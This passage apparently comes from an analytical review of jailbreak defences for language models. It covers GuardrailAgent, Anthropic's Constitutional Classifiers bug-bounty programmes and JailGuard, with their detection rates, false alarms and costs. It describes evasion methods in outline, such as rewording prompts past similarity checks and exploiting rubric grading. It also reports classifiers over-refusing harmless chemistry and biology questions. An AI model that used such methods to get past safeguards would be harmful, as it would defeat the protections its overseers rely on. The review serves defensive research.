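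Two success rates in the table fell when the attack adapted, both for AutoDAN-Turbo on Qwen2.5, by three points against RESTA and four against SmoothLLM. An adaptive attacker could have reused the static prompts and done no worse, so either the adaptive search was weak or the results vary by several points between runs. If the results vary that much, the one-point rise for the noise search on Qwen2.5 is meaningless, and the seven-point rises on the other two models are uncertain.

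Lin, Niu and colleagues describe an adaptive attacker as someone who knows the defence, but PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo seem to have had no information about it except its responses. Both attacks were designed to get past a model's safety training, so an attack designed to get past the noise search could do better. The paper gives no query budget, so a reader can't tell whether the attacks had stopped improving or had run out of attempts.

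The false-alarm rates also differed, but this probably favours erase-and-check and SmoothLLM, which interfered much more with ordinary instructions than the noise search did. The adaptive test leaves out GuardReasoner, which would be a more interesting comparison.

### GuardrailAgent and a detector that learns

In *GuardrailAgent*, Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026) propose a detector that also adapts. Its two agents, both running on the language model GPT-4.1-mini, look up suspicious text in collections of known attacks.

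The input agent first compares a prompt with about 2,400 known jailbreak prompts and blocks it if it closely resembles them. If not, the agent checks the prompt against summaries of attack strategies from 30 research papers. The protected model answers any prompt that passes both checks, and the output agent then compares the answer with about 900 answers that earlier jailbreaks produced.

When the output agent catches an attack that the input agent missed, the system adds the prompt to its collection. It can also regularly search the web for new datasets and papers. In one experiment, Chang and colleagues started with no outside material and let the system learn only from its own misses. After about 90 attack prompts, the input agent's detection rate rose from 3.3% to 80%.

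With full collections, GuardrailAgent caught 93.9% of attacks on ChatGLM3-6B, a small open model. Llama Guard 4 caught 72.0% and OpenAI's moderation service 39.6%. But GuardrailAgent also flagged 1.6% of 1,000 harmless prompts, while Llama Guard 4 flagged 0.1%. Llama Guard 4 could have caught more attacks with a lower threshold before reaching GuardrailAgent's false-alarm rate.

These results are weak evidence about unfamiliar attacks because the 30 papers include the ones that introduced GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP, four of the attacks in the test. Two other attack types tested, AIM and DevMode, come from a published set of handwritten jailbreaks that also supplied part of the system's collection. GuardrailAgent caught every AIM and DevMode prompt. It did worse on PAIR and TAP, which write new text for each request, detecting between 70% and 91% of prompts depending on the attack and the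 protected model.

In one of two adaptive tests, Chang and colleagues added prompt injections of five known types to jailbreak prompts to make the input agent unsure of its verdict. The agent's detection rate was 93.1% without an injection and between 85.9% and 93.1% with one. They found no injection that reliably manipulated the agent, and attribute the drop to the added text making the jailbreaks look less like known examples.

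That explanation matters for improving the detector, but the attacker benefits either way. In the worst case, the share of attacks that the input agent missed rose from 6.9% to 14.1%. The attacker's true gain may be smaller, because Chang and colleagues report only whether the agent detected these prompts, not whether they still worked as jailbreaks.

The other test did measure whether the jailbreaks still worked. Chang and colleagues had a language model reword 1,440 jailbreak prompts, for up to 20 rounds each, to get them past the similarity check, which flags prompts that closely resemble known ones. This worked for 232 prompts. Of those, 48 also got past the rest of the input agent, and 20 jailbroke ChatGLM3-6B, or 1.4% of the original 1,440.

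The original prompts had done better, with 6.9% getting past the input agent and 4.9% (about 71 prompts) jailbreaking the model. Chang and colleagues suggest that the rewording removed some of what made the jailbreaks effective. They are probably right, which means the experiment mainly shows that the rewording was a bad attack. An attacker who tried both versions of every prompt would have succeeded with between 71 and 91 of them, or 4.9% to 6.3%.

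Chang and colleagues' test of GuardrailAgent specifies the attacker's feedback (a similarity score), the number of rounds and what counts as success. However, the attacker stopped rewording a prompt as soon as it passed the similarity check, whether or not it could get past the rest of the system. A stronger test would have let the attack continue until it beat the whole system or used up its budget. The researchers also didn't test an attacker who tries to influence what GuardrailAgent learns, a risk that ordinary classifiers don't face once their training has ended.

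### Paying people to attack Anthropic's classifiers

Automated attacks are limited to the strategies their designers gave them, while a person can change plans to exploit an unexpected weakness. Anthropic therefore paid outsiders to attack the prototype of its Constitutional Classifiers. It ran the programme through HackerOne, a company that organises rewards for finding security flaws (Sharma et al.).

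About 800 people applied and Anthropic invited 405, including academics, experienced testers and newcomers. Around 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 prompts and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Anthropic told the testers how the system was built and asked them to find one strategy that would make the model answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A report could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many questions it answered, and Anthropic paid $95,000 in total.

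Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that the testers spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The paper's claim of "over 3,000" hours comes from this estimate, which may be too high because it relies partly on hours that testers reported themselves.

To grade the reports, Sharma and colleagues had a model without safety training answer each question. Another model turned these answers into a rubric listing the key points a detailed answer would contain. A grading model then counted how many of these points appeared in a tester's answer. The answer passed if it scored at least half the average for answers from the model without safety training.

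None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, and nine passed on more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required answers as detailed as those from the model without safety training, no report passed on more than five questions, and no tester passed on more than six even with all their reports combined. Only four reports passed on the hardest question and over 30 passed on the easiest, so the outcome depends on which ten questions Anthropic chose.

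The rubric is an imperfect measure of danger. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful reports mainly exploited the grading, for example with long answers that earned points by including a lot of material. They believe many of these answers would have been much less useful than their scores suggest. But testers received the full reward for a question if their answer had half the detail, so they had little reason to find out whether they could get more.

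Sharma and colleagues don't count the apparent universal jailbreak that depended on a programming error. Excluding it is reasonable in a test of the classifiers, but the jailbreak would count in a test of the service, because the tester got forbidden text from the defended system. Cunningham and colleagues later concluded from their own work that errors in the surrounding software can be effective jailbreaks.

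The biggest limitation is the prototype's false-alarm rate. It refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, so no company could have offered it to customers. The experiment showed that a very strict classifier can resist months of attacks by motivated people, but it couldn't show whether a usable one would.

For about a week in February 2025, Anthropic let the public test a version that refused far fewer requests. Anthropic reported that four participants passed all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

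### How much the classifiers contributed

Sharma and colleagues also replayed a random tenth of the testers' prompts against other versions of the system. About 16% succeeded against a model without safety training, 14% against the ordinary safety-trained model, 2% when they added the input classifier and 0.5% when they added both classifiers.

The 16% is surprisingly low for an unprotected model. Sharma and colleagues think that, to get past the classifiers, the testers had often changed a question's meaning so much that the answer no longer covered the original one. The replay is also a static test for every system except the prototype. Someone attacking the safety-trained model alone wouldn't have needed such contorted prompts and would have succeeded far more often than 14% of the time. A separate automated test on chemical weapons used prompts that worked on a model without safety training.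 In that test, 86% of attacks also succeeded against the ordinary safety-trained model, and fewer than 5% succeeded once it had classifiers.

To illustrate how much a partly successful attack would help someone make a weapon, Sharma and colleagues model a multi-step process in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the process had ten steps and each required a detailed answer, the attacker would get all ten 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, of the time.

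This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, and that the attacker can't fill the gaps from other sources. Sharma and colleagues call their model illustrative. With a universal jailbreak, the steps would no longer be independent, and the attacker would get nearly every answer at once.

### Twenty-one vulnerabilities in four systems

Cunningham and colleagues repeated the exercise with four later systems. They used eight questions, again about weapons, and the maximum reward was between $25,000 and $35,000. They defined a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that passed on at least six of the eight questions, judged by the same half-detail standard as before. They compared systems by the number of these vulnerabilities per query, because testers put much more work into some systems than others.

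| System | Protected model | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Per 100,000 queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 1.87 | 1.00–3.20 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.88 | 0.11–3.20 |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.88 | 0.29–2.05 |
| Production system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | about 198,000 | 0.51 | 0.01–2.81 |

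False alarms are less of a problem here than in the first programme. Cunningham and colleagues set the classifiers' thresholds to give the same refusal rate, 0.1%, on a collection of ordinary conversations. All four systems refused less than 0.1% of real traffic.

The rates themselves seem to show steady progress, but they rest on very few events. The intervals in the last column, which aren't in the paper, show how uncertain they are. They treat vulnerabilities as rare, independent events that follow a Poisson distribution. If the expected number is λ, the probability of finding exactly k is

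P(k) = e^(−λ) · λᵏ / k!.

For the exchange classifier, k was 2. The upper limit of the interval is the λ at which two or fewer findings would have a probability of only 2.5%:

e^(−λ) · (1 + λ + λ²/2) = 0.025, which gives λ = 7.22.

The lower limit is the λ at which two or more findings would have a probability of 2.5%:

1 − e^(−λ) · (1 + λ) = 0.025, which gives λ = 0.24.

Dividing the limits on λ for the newer system by 226,000 queries gives an interval of 0.11 to 3.20 vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries. For the 13 vulnerabilities in the older pair of classifiers, the limits on λ are 6.92 and 22.23, or 1.00 to 3.20 per 100,000 queries. The older system's interval lies inside the newer one's.

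Intervals can overlap even when a difference is real, so a direct comparison is also useful. The exchange classifier received 24.5% of the 921,000 queries to these two systems. If both systems were equally vulnerable, each of the 15 vulnerabilities would have had a 24.5% chance of being found there, and two or fewer would have been found there about 25% of the time. The measured rate fell by more than half, but a difference that large in the exchange classifier's favour could easily be luck. The same calculation gives a probability of 15% for the production system compared with the older pair.

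Pooling the results from the three newer systems makes the evidence stronger. All three read the question and answer together, and testers found eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries to them. If these systems were as vulnerable as the older pair, testers would have found so few only about 4.5% of the time. This suggests that reading the whole exchange helps, although it doesn't show which of the three is best.

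The Poisson calculation probably understates the uncertainty, because one talented tester may find several related vulnerabilities, and thousands of queries may come from one person repeating the same failed idea. Cunningham and colleagues also counted only queries from users whom the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time, to exclude people who used the free access for other purposes. This filter would also have excluded a tester skilled enough to avoid most refusals.

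The conditions also changed between systems. For the cascade and the production system, Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers sample questions with their rubrics, and removed the credit allowance that had limited queries. They also shifted the rewards towards attacks that answered more questions. Sample rubrics should help testers find vulnerabilities with fewer queries, while unlimited access may encourage them to send more careless ones, and it is not known which effect was larger.

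The protected models also differed. Cunningham and colleagues think this had little effect on the comparison between the older pair and the exchange classifier, because Sharma and colleagues had found that the classifiers contribute much more to security than the model's own training. That is plausible, but a more capable model may answer disguised questions better, and one with better safety training may refuse more of the attacks that get past the classifiers. The experiment can't separate these effects from improvements in the classifiers.

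### What "no universal jailbreak found" means

Cunningham and colleagues report that no one found a universal jailbreak for the production system in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, meaning that no single attack passed on all eight questions at half the detail an unprotected model would give. Elsewhere, the paper defines a universal jailbreak as a strategy that works on a majority of questions. The one high-risk vulnerability testers found, after 30 hours of work, meets that broader definition because it passed on at least six of the eight.

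Under the stricter definition, testers found four universal jailbreaks for the older pair of classifiers and reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. They found one for the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours, and none for the cascade or the production system.

Participants in the reward programme sent 569,000 queries to the cascade without finding a universal jailbreak. According to a footnote, experts outside the programme did find some, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Whether a jailbreak was found therefore depended on who was looking and what tools they had. The paper reports no comparable attempt by outside experts on the production system.

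Even for attackers like those in the programme, finding nothing leaves room for a fairly high rate. If such testers found universal jailbreaks at an average rate of r per hour, the probability of finding none in 1,736 hours would be

e^(−1736·r).

This is 5% when r is about 1/580. The result is therefore compatible with one universal jailbreak for every 580 hours of work, or about 14.5 weeks for one person working 40 hours a week. A well-funded group could pay for many times that much work.

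The result shows that a universal jailbreak for the production system wasn't easy to find. People who knew what to look for and could earn up to $35,000 spent months of combined time on it without success. Most people who might misuse a chatbot have less skill and patience, but they can use a jailbreak that someone else publishes. Protection therefore depends partly on how well the system resists the most capable attackers and how quickly Anthropic notices and blocks a strategy that has started to circulate.

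In all of these human tests, people asked a chatbot questions about weapons. The tests don't measure how well the same classifiers would resist someone who needs only one harmful answer, or how well a detector would catch an instruction hidden in a CV, where a single success may be enough for the attacker.

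## False alarms and running costs

Researchers' test sets contain many attacks, but most of the prompts that a public chatbot receives are harmless. Zhang and colleagues tested JailGuard on a set of text prompts in which 40% were attacks, and presented this ratio as a simulation of real traffic. Four out of five prompts that JailGuard flagged in their test were attacks. On a real service, where attacks are rarer, fewer than one in a hundred flagged prompts could be attacks.

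### Why rare attacks make false alarms decisive

If p is the share of prompts that are attacks, D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

precision = p·D / (p·D + (1 − p)·F).

For JailGuard, D is 86.10% and F is about 13.8%. With p at 40%, the formula gives the measured precision of 80.6%.

If one prompt in a thousand is an attack, a million prompts contain 1,000 attacks. JailGuard flags 861 of them, along with about 138,000 of the 999,000 harmless prompts. Precision falls to about 0.6%, or about 160 false alarms for each attack detected.

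The table shows how precision depends on the share of prompts that are attacks. The last column is for a hypothetical detector that catches as many attacks as JailGuard but flags only 0.05% of harmless prompts.

| Share of prompts that are attacks | Precision, 13.8% false alarms | Precision, 0.05% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 80.6% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 41% | 99.5% |
| 1% | 5.9% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 63% |
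| 0.01% | 0.06% | 15% |

At one attack per thousand prompts, catching every attack would raise JailGuard's precision only from 0.62% to 0.72%. For half of the flagged prompts to be attacks, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.

If false alarms are independent, a user who sends 20 harmless prompts a day would have a 95% chance of at least one false alarm each day with JailGuard and a 1% chance with the imaginary detector. Having people review the flagged prompts wouldn't solve the problem, because at one minute per prompt, the 139,000 flagged prompts in the example would take about 2,300 hours.

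### Refusal rates on real traffic

Anthropic has published false-alarm figures from real use. Sharma and colleagues ran their classifiers for chemical weapons on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations from Claude.ai, and the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points. That is only 19 conversations, so the true increase could plausibly be between 0.2 and 0.6 points. Cunningham and colleagues measured a flag rate of 0.05% in the month-long shadow deployment of the 2026 system.

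These rates are far below JailGuard's 13.8%, but the figures aren't directly comparable. Anthropic's classifiers detect content about a few kinds of weapons, and very few harmless conversations come close to that subject. JailGuard is meant to catch jailbreaks on any subject, as well as injections. A company that wanted equally strict protection against fraud, hacking and self-harm would need more rules or more classifiers, and each would add false alarms.

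Classifiers that cover more topics seem to raise more false alarms. When Sharma and colleagues used similar methods to cover biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as chemical ones, the classifiers wrongly flagged about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic, over four times the increase for chemical weapons alone. The wider scope may not explain the whole gap, because the thresholds and training data may also have differed.

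The drop from 0.38% to 0.05% also overstates the benefit of the new design. Cunningham and colleagues' version of the older design, with separate input and output classifiers, refused only 0.073% of traffic, so most of the improvement probably came from better training or different thresholds. The two-stage cascade of language models refused 0.036%, slightly less than the much cheaper probe-based production system.

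The flag rate in the shadow deployment includes any real attacks, so the false-alarm rate was at most 0.05%. If the classifiers caught at least half of all attempts to get information about these weapons, the same figure means that such attempts made up no more than 0.1% of traffic.

### Harmless questions on sensitive subjects

An average false-alarm rate over all traffic can hide a much higher rate for a small group of users. Sharma and colleagues also tested their chemical-weapons classifiers on 1,000 harmless chemistry conversations. The protected model refused 3.6% of these on its own, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The classifiers flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU but 26.05% of those in GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. A chemist would therefore notice these classifiers far more often than the average user. Larger classifiers generally raised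 fewer false alarms on such questions at the same level of robustness, so part of the problem seems to be the limited ability of small classifiers to process advanced chemistry.

General moderation classifiers also raise false alarms on harmless prompts that sound harmful. XSTest, a set of prompts designed to measure this, includes questions such as how to kill a computer process. OR-Bench is another collection of harmless prompts that safety systems tend to refuse. *PGuard* (2026), which presents a detector that reads the protected model's hidden states, compared several classifiers on both sets. The classifiers' average false-alarm rates ranged from 6.12% to 22.41%.

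On more ordinary harmless text, PGuard flagged between 3.69% and 5.05% of prompts. Qwen3Guard flagged more, but the researchers ran it in its strict mode. These figures are a better comparison for JailGuard than Anthropic's are, because these classifiers cover many kinds of harm. They are lower than 13.8% but still too high for a service that blocks every flagged prompt. If one prompt in a thousand were an attack, a classifier with a 4% false-alarm rate and a 90% detection rate would be right about only 2% of the prompts it flagged.

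Some classifiers do better on XSTest. Arbiter, the classifier in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026), flagged 4.80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest without having trained on that set. The paper concludes that Arbiter does not tend to refuse too much. That conclusion is generous given that Arbiter flagged nearly one in twenty harmless prompts, although few real users send prompts as awkward as these.

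A false-alarm rate on a difficult test set can't be converted into a rate on real traffic. When Sharma and colleagues chose their thresholds, they allowed the classifiers to raise the refusal rate on OR-Bench by up to five percentage points over the model alone. On Claude.ai traffic, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 points. Difficult test sets are more useful for finding which harmless prompts a classifier gets wrong.

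Reactions to single words are the most obvious cause of false alarms, but they seem to explain only some of them. In an error analysis of its own classifier, *GLiGuard* (2026) found that most genuine false alarms came from trigger words in harmless contexts. In *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025), GPT-4o judged comments that people had labelled as harmless. It was more likely to flag a comment that contained an offensive term, but about half of its false alarms were on comments without one. Training a classifier to ignore words like "kill" in harmless contexts would not prevent false alarms of that kind.

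Some apparent errors are mistakes in the test labels. GLiGuard's test data included accounts of accidents that labellers had marked as unsafe, such as a cyclist's story of falling over the handlebars and injuring two fingers. The classifier passed these accounts, which counted as misses. A classifier trained to agree with such labels would score better on the test but annoy more users by flagging harmless text.

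The effect of a filter is harder to measure inside a finished product. *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) asked chatbots harmless technical questions that required numerical answers, including one about the strength of steel. ChatGPT failed on more than half of them. Its text was often reduced, while the accompanying images were correct. The researchers suspect that a filter removed details after the model had written its answer, but a product that favours brief text alongside pictures could also produce this result.

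The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the service does next. Punto Informatico's *Fable 5* (2026), an Italian news report, describes researchers' complaints that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 wouldn't answer harmless biology questions. When its classifier flags a prompt, the service switches to a less capable model, Opus 5. This had been happening with almost all biology queries. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules, consulted experts and updated the training data. The new version blocks 85% fewer harmless queries, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5.

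We can't tell how many false alarms remain after the 85% reduction without knowing the original rate. If the first version had blocked half of all harmless biology questions, the new one would still block 7.5%. A user who gets an answer from a weaker model loses less than one who gets a refusal, so a service that falls back to a weaker model can tolerate more false alarms.

### What a perturbation test costs

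A classifier reads a prompt or an exchange once, while JailGuard makes the protected model answer eight more times, once for each altered copy of the prompt. Zhang and colleagues report that one copy uses about 450 tokens, so eight use 3,600 to 4,000, or about $0.01 at GPT-3.5 prices. A million prompts would therefore cost about $10,000. They note that GPT-4o, a newer model, cost over twice as much as GPT-3.5.

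One answer takes one to two seconds. The whole check also takes one to two seconds if the service runs all eight copies in a single batch, but this needs more memory. On MiniGPT-4, eight copies added 3.95 GB (25.2%) to the 15.68 GB the model already used.

The 25.2% increase in memory understates the computing resources the test uses. Memory grows slowly because all eight copies share one set of model parameters, but the processor still has to compute eight answers. On a busy service, this takes up capacity that could have served other users. The extra computation is roughly eight times that of answering the prompt once, whereas Anthropic's first pair of classifiers added 23.7% to the overhead of running the model.

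Real conversations can also be much longer than the prompts in JailGuard's test. The Claude.ai exchanges that Sharma and colleagues used for their cost estimate averaged almost 20,000 tokens, including the answer. Eight copies would use about 160,000 tokens, some 40 times Zhang and colleagues' figure. The service could process fewer tokens by altering only the newest message and reusing its computations for the earlier ones, but an attack hidden in those earlier messages would remain intact in every copy.

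The simplest way to save money with JailGuard is to use fewer copies. Zhang and colleagues recommend four to six when resources are limited. Using fewer copies would also reduce false alarms, but JailGuard would miss more attacks.

The noise search by Lin, Niu and colleagues has a more awkward cost structure. It stops early only when the model refuses, which almost never happens with a harmless prompt, so harmless prompts use the whole search budget. With a budget of 50 tries, a million prompts that include 1,000 attacks would require

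999,000 × 50 ≈ 50 million

additional model calls for the harmless prompts alone. Even if every attack also used the full budget, the attacks would account for only 0.1% of the calls.

Lin, Niu and colleagues measure efficiency by the number of tries the search needs to find jailbreaks. Their search averaged 18.0 tries on Qwen2.5, where a brute-force search averaged 29.1, and 2.65 on Llama 2. These figures show that the search finds refusals quickly, but they are almost no help in estimating its cost on ordinary traffic. A faster search saves money on that traffic only if it lets the operator set a smaller search budget.

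Each try can take much less computation than a full answer, because a refusal usually appears in the first few words. If 20 tokens were enough, 50 tries would generate 1,000 tokens, compared with an average of 607 for an answer on Claude.ai. When the noise is in the last token, the service can also reuse its computations for everything before it. But if the tries ran one after another and each took half a second, a user with a harmless prompt would wait an extra 25 seconds. Running several at once would shorten the delay without reducing the computation.

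### Long answers, reasoning models and agents

Perturbation tests become harder to run as answers get longer. If a user asks for a 2,000-token report, JailGuard has to generate 16,000 tokens for its eight copies. The service can't show the report as the model writes it, because JailGuard can't classify the prompt until the other answers are ready. Comparing only the first 200 tokens would take less computation, but would miss an injection that changes only the last paragraph. Even a comparison of complete reports might miss it, because a short change barely affects the average word vector of a long text.

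Reasoning models, which write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, make this worse. If a model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning, eight copies require 40,000 tokens before any answer begins. The noise search also loses its main saving, because a refusal may come only after the reasoning. In that case, 50 tries would require 250,000 tokens.

Agents are the hardest case because a trial run can have real effects. If an agent can send email, eight unrestricted trial runs could send eight emails. The service could stop each run when the agent first asks to use a tool, and compare the requests instead of carrying them out. This works for the first step of a task, but later steps depend on what the tools return, so the operator would need simulated tools with realistic results to test a whole task. Allowing only tools that read information isn't completely safe, since a request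 to an outside website can itself pass on private data.

An agent also needs more checks than a chatbot does, because an injection can arrive with any document it reads. Suppose an agent opens 30 web pages during a task and JailGuard checks each one. This takes 240 trial runs. If each check has a 13.8% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, the probability of at least one false alarm is

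1 − 0.862³⁰ ≈ 99%.

A false-alarm rate that looks tolerable on single prompts can make a detector unusable for agents, because each task involves many checks and nearly every harmless task could set off the detector. With a false-alarm rate of 0.05% per check, about 1.5% of harmless tasks would set it off.

### A cheap classifier first, then a perturbation test

An operator could limit these costs by running a lightweight classifier on all traffic and a perturbation test only on the prompts it flags. The service would block a prompt only if the perturbation test flagged it too. Anthropic's cascade uses the same principle with a different second stage.

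As an illustration, suppose again that a million prompts include 1,000 attacks. Assume that the classifier costs 5% as much as an ordinary answer, catches 90% of attacks and flags 5% of harmless prompts, rates close to those in the PGuard comparison. Assume also that JailGuard costs as much as eight answers, that it catches attacks and flags harmless prompts at its measured rates, and that the two detectors make their mistakes independently.

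The classifier passes on 900 attacks and 49,950 harmless prompts, or about 5.1% of traffic. The average cost per prompt, in units of one ordinary answer, is

C = 0.05 + 0.051 × 8 ≈ 0.46.

| Arrangement | Attacks caught | False alarms | Precision | Extra cost per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 900 | 49,950 | 1.8% | 0.05 answers |
| JailGuard alone | 861 | about 138,000 | 0.6% | 8 answers |
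| Classifier, then JailGuard | 775 | about 6,900 | 10% | 0.46 answers |

Combining the classifier with JailGuard costs about a seventeenth as much as running JailGuard on every prompt and raises a twentieth as many false alarms. It also delays only about one prompt in 20. However, it misses 225 attacks, compared with 100 for the classifier alone.

The number of false alarms depends heavily on the assumption of independence, which is probably wrong. The harmless prompts that a moderation classifier flags will often mention crime, weapons or drugs, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that JailGuard also has trouble with seemingly toxic prompts. In a later test by another group, JailGuard flagged up to 44.5% of harmless prompts that looked harmful. At that rate, the combination would raise about 22,000 false alarms and its precision would be 3.4%. The number of attacks caught depends less on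 independence, because if the classifier catches 900 of the 1,000 attacks and JailGuard would catch 861, they must have at least 761 in common.

The first stage also has to be able to detect the attacks the operator expects. Moderation classifiers miss most injections, so a service that used one as its first stage would not pass those injections on to JailGuard. An operator worried about hidden instructions in CVs would need a first stage trained on injections, or would have to send every outside document to the second stage.

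Lowering the classifier's threshold would let fewer attacks through, but every additional 1% of traffic sent to JailGuard would add 0.08 to the average number of answers generated per prompt. Replacing JailGuard with the 50-try noise search would raise that average to about 2.6 if each try produced a full answer. The increase would be much smaller if the first few words of each answer were enough.

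Blocking a prompt when either detector flags it would catch more attacks. If the detectors' mistakes were independent, this would catch about 986 of the 1,000 attacks but also flag about 18% of harmless prompts. JailGuard would also have to run on nearly all traffic. Zhang and colleagues also warn that simply combining detectors designed for different attacks can produce many false alarms.

For future work, Zhang and colleagues suggest a different kind of filter, which would recognise harmless prompts that are open-ended or seem toxic and keep them from causing false alarms. Open-ended requests may be easy enough to recognise, although many jailbreaks also ask for a story. Telling harmless prompts that seem toxic apart from attacks, however, is the problem the detector itself is supposed to solve.

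Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Lin, Niu and colleagues tested a low-compute classifier followed by a perturbation test. The closest tested system is Anthropic's production cascade, but its second stage is another classifier. *PGuard* also describes a two-stage system in which a detector scores all traffic and a separate reasoning model judges only the flagged content.

Anthropic's probe and classifier work better together because they make different mistakes, which is some reason to think a perturbation test could work as a second stage. A perturbation test measures changes in the model's behaviour rather than classifying the text, so its mistakes might differ even more from a classifier's. An operator would have to run both detectors on the same real traffic and count the harmless prompts that both flag to find out.
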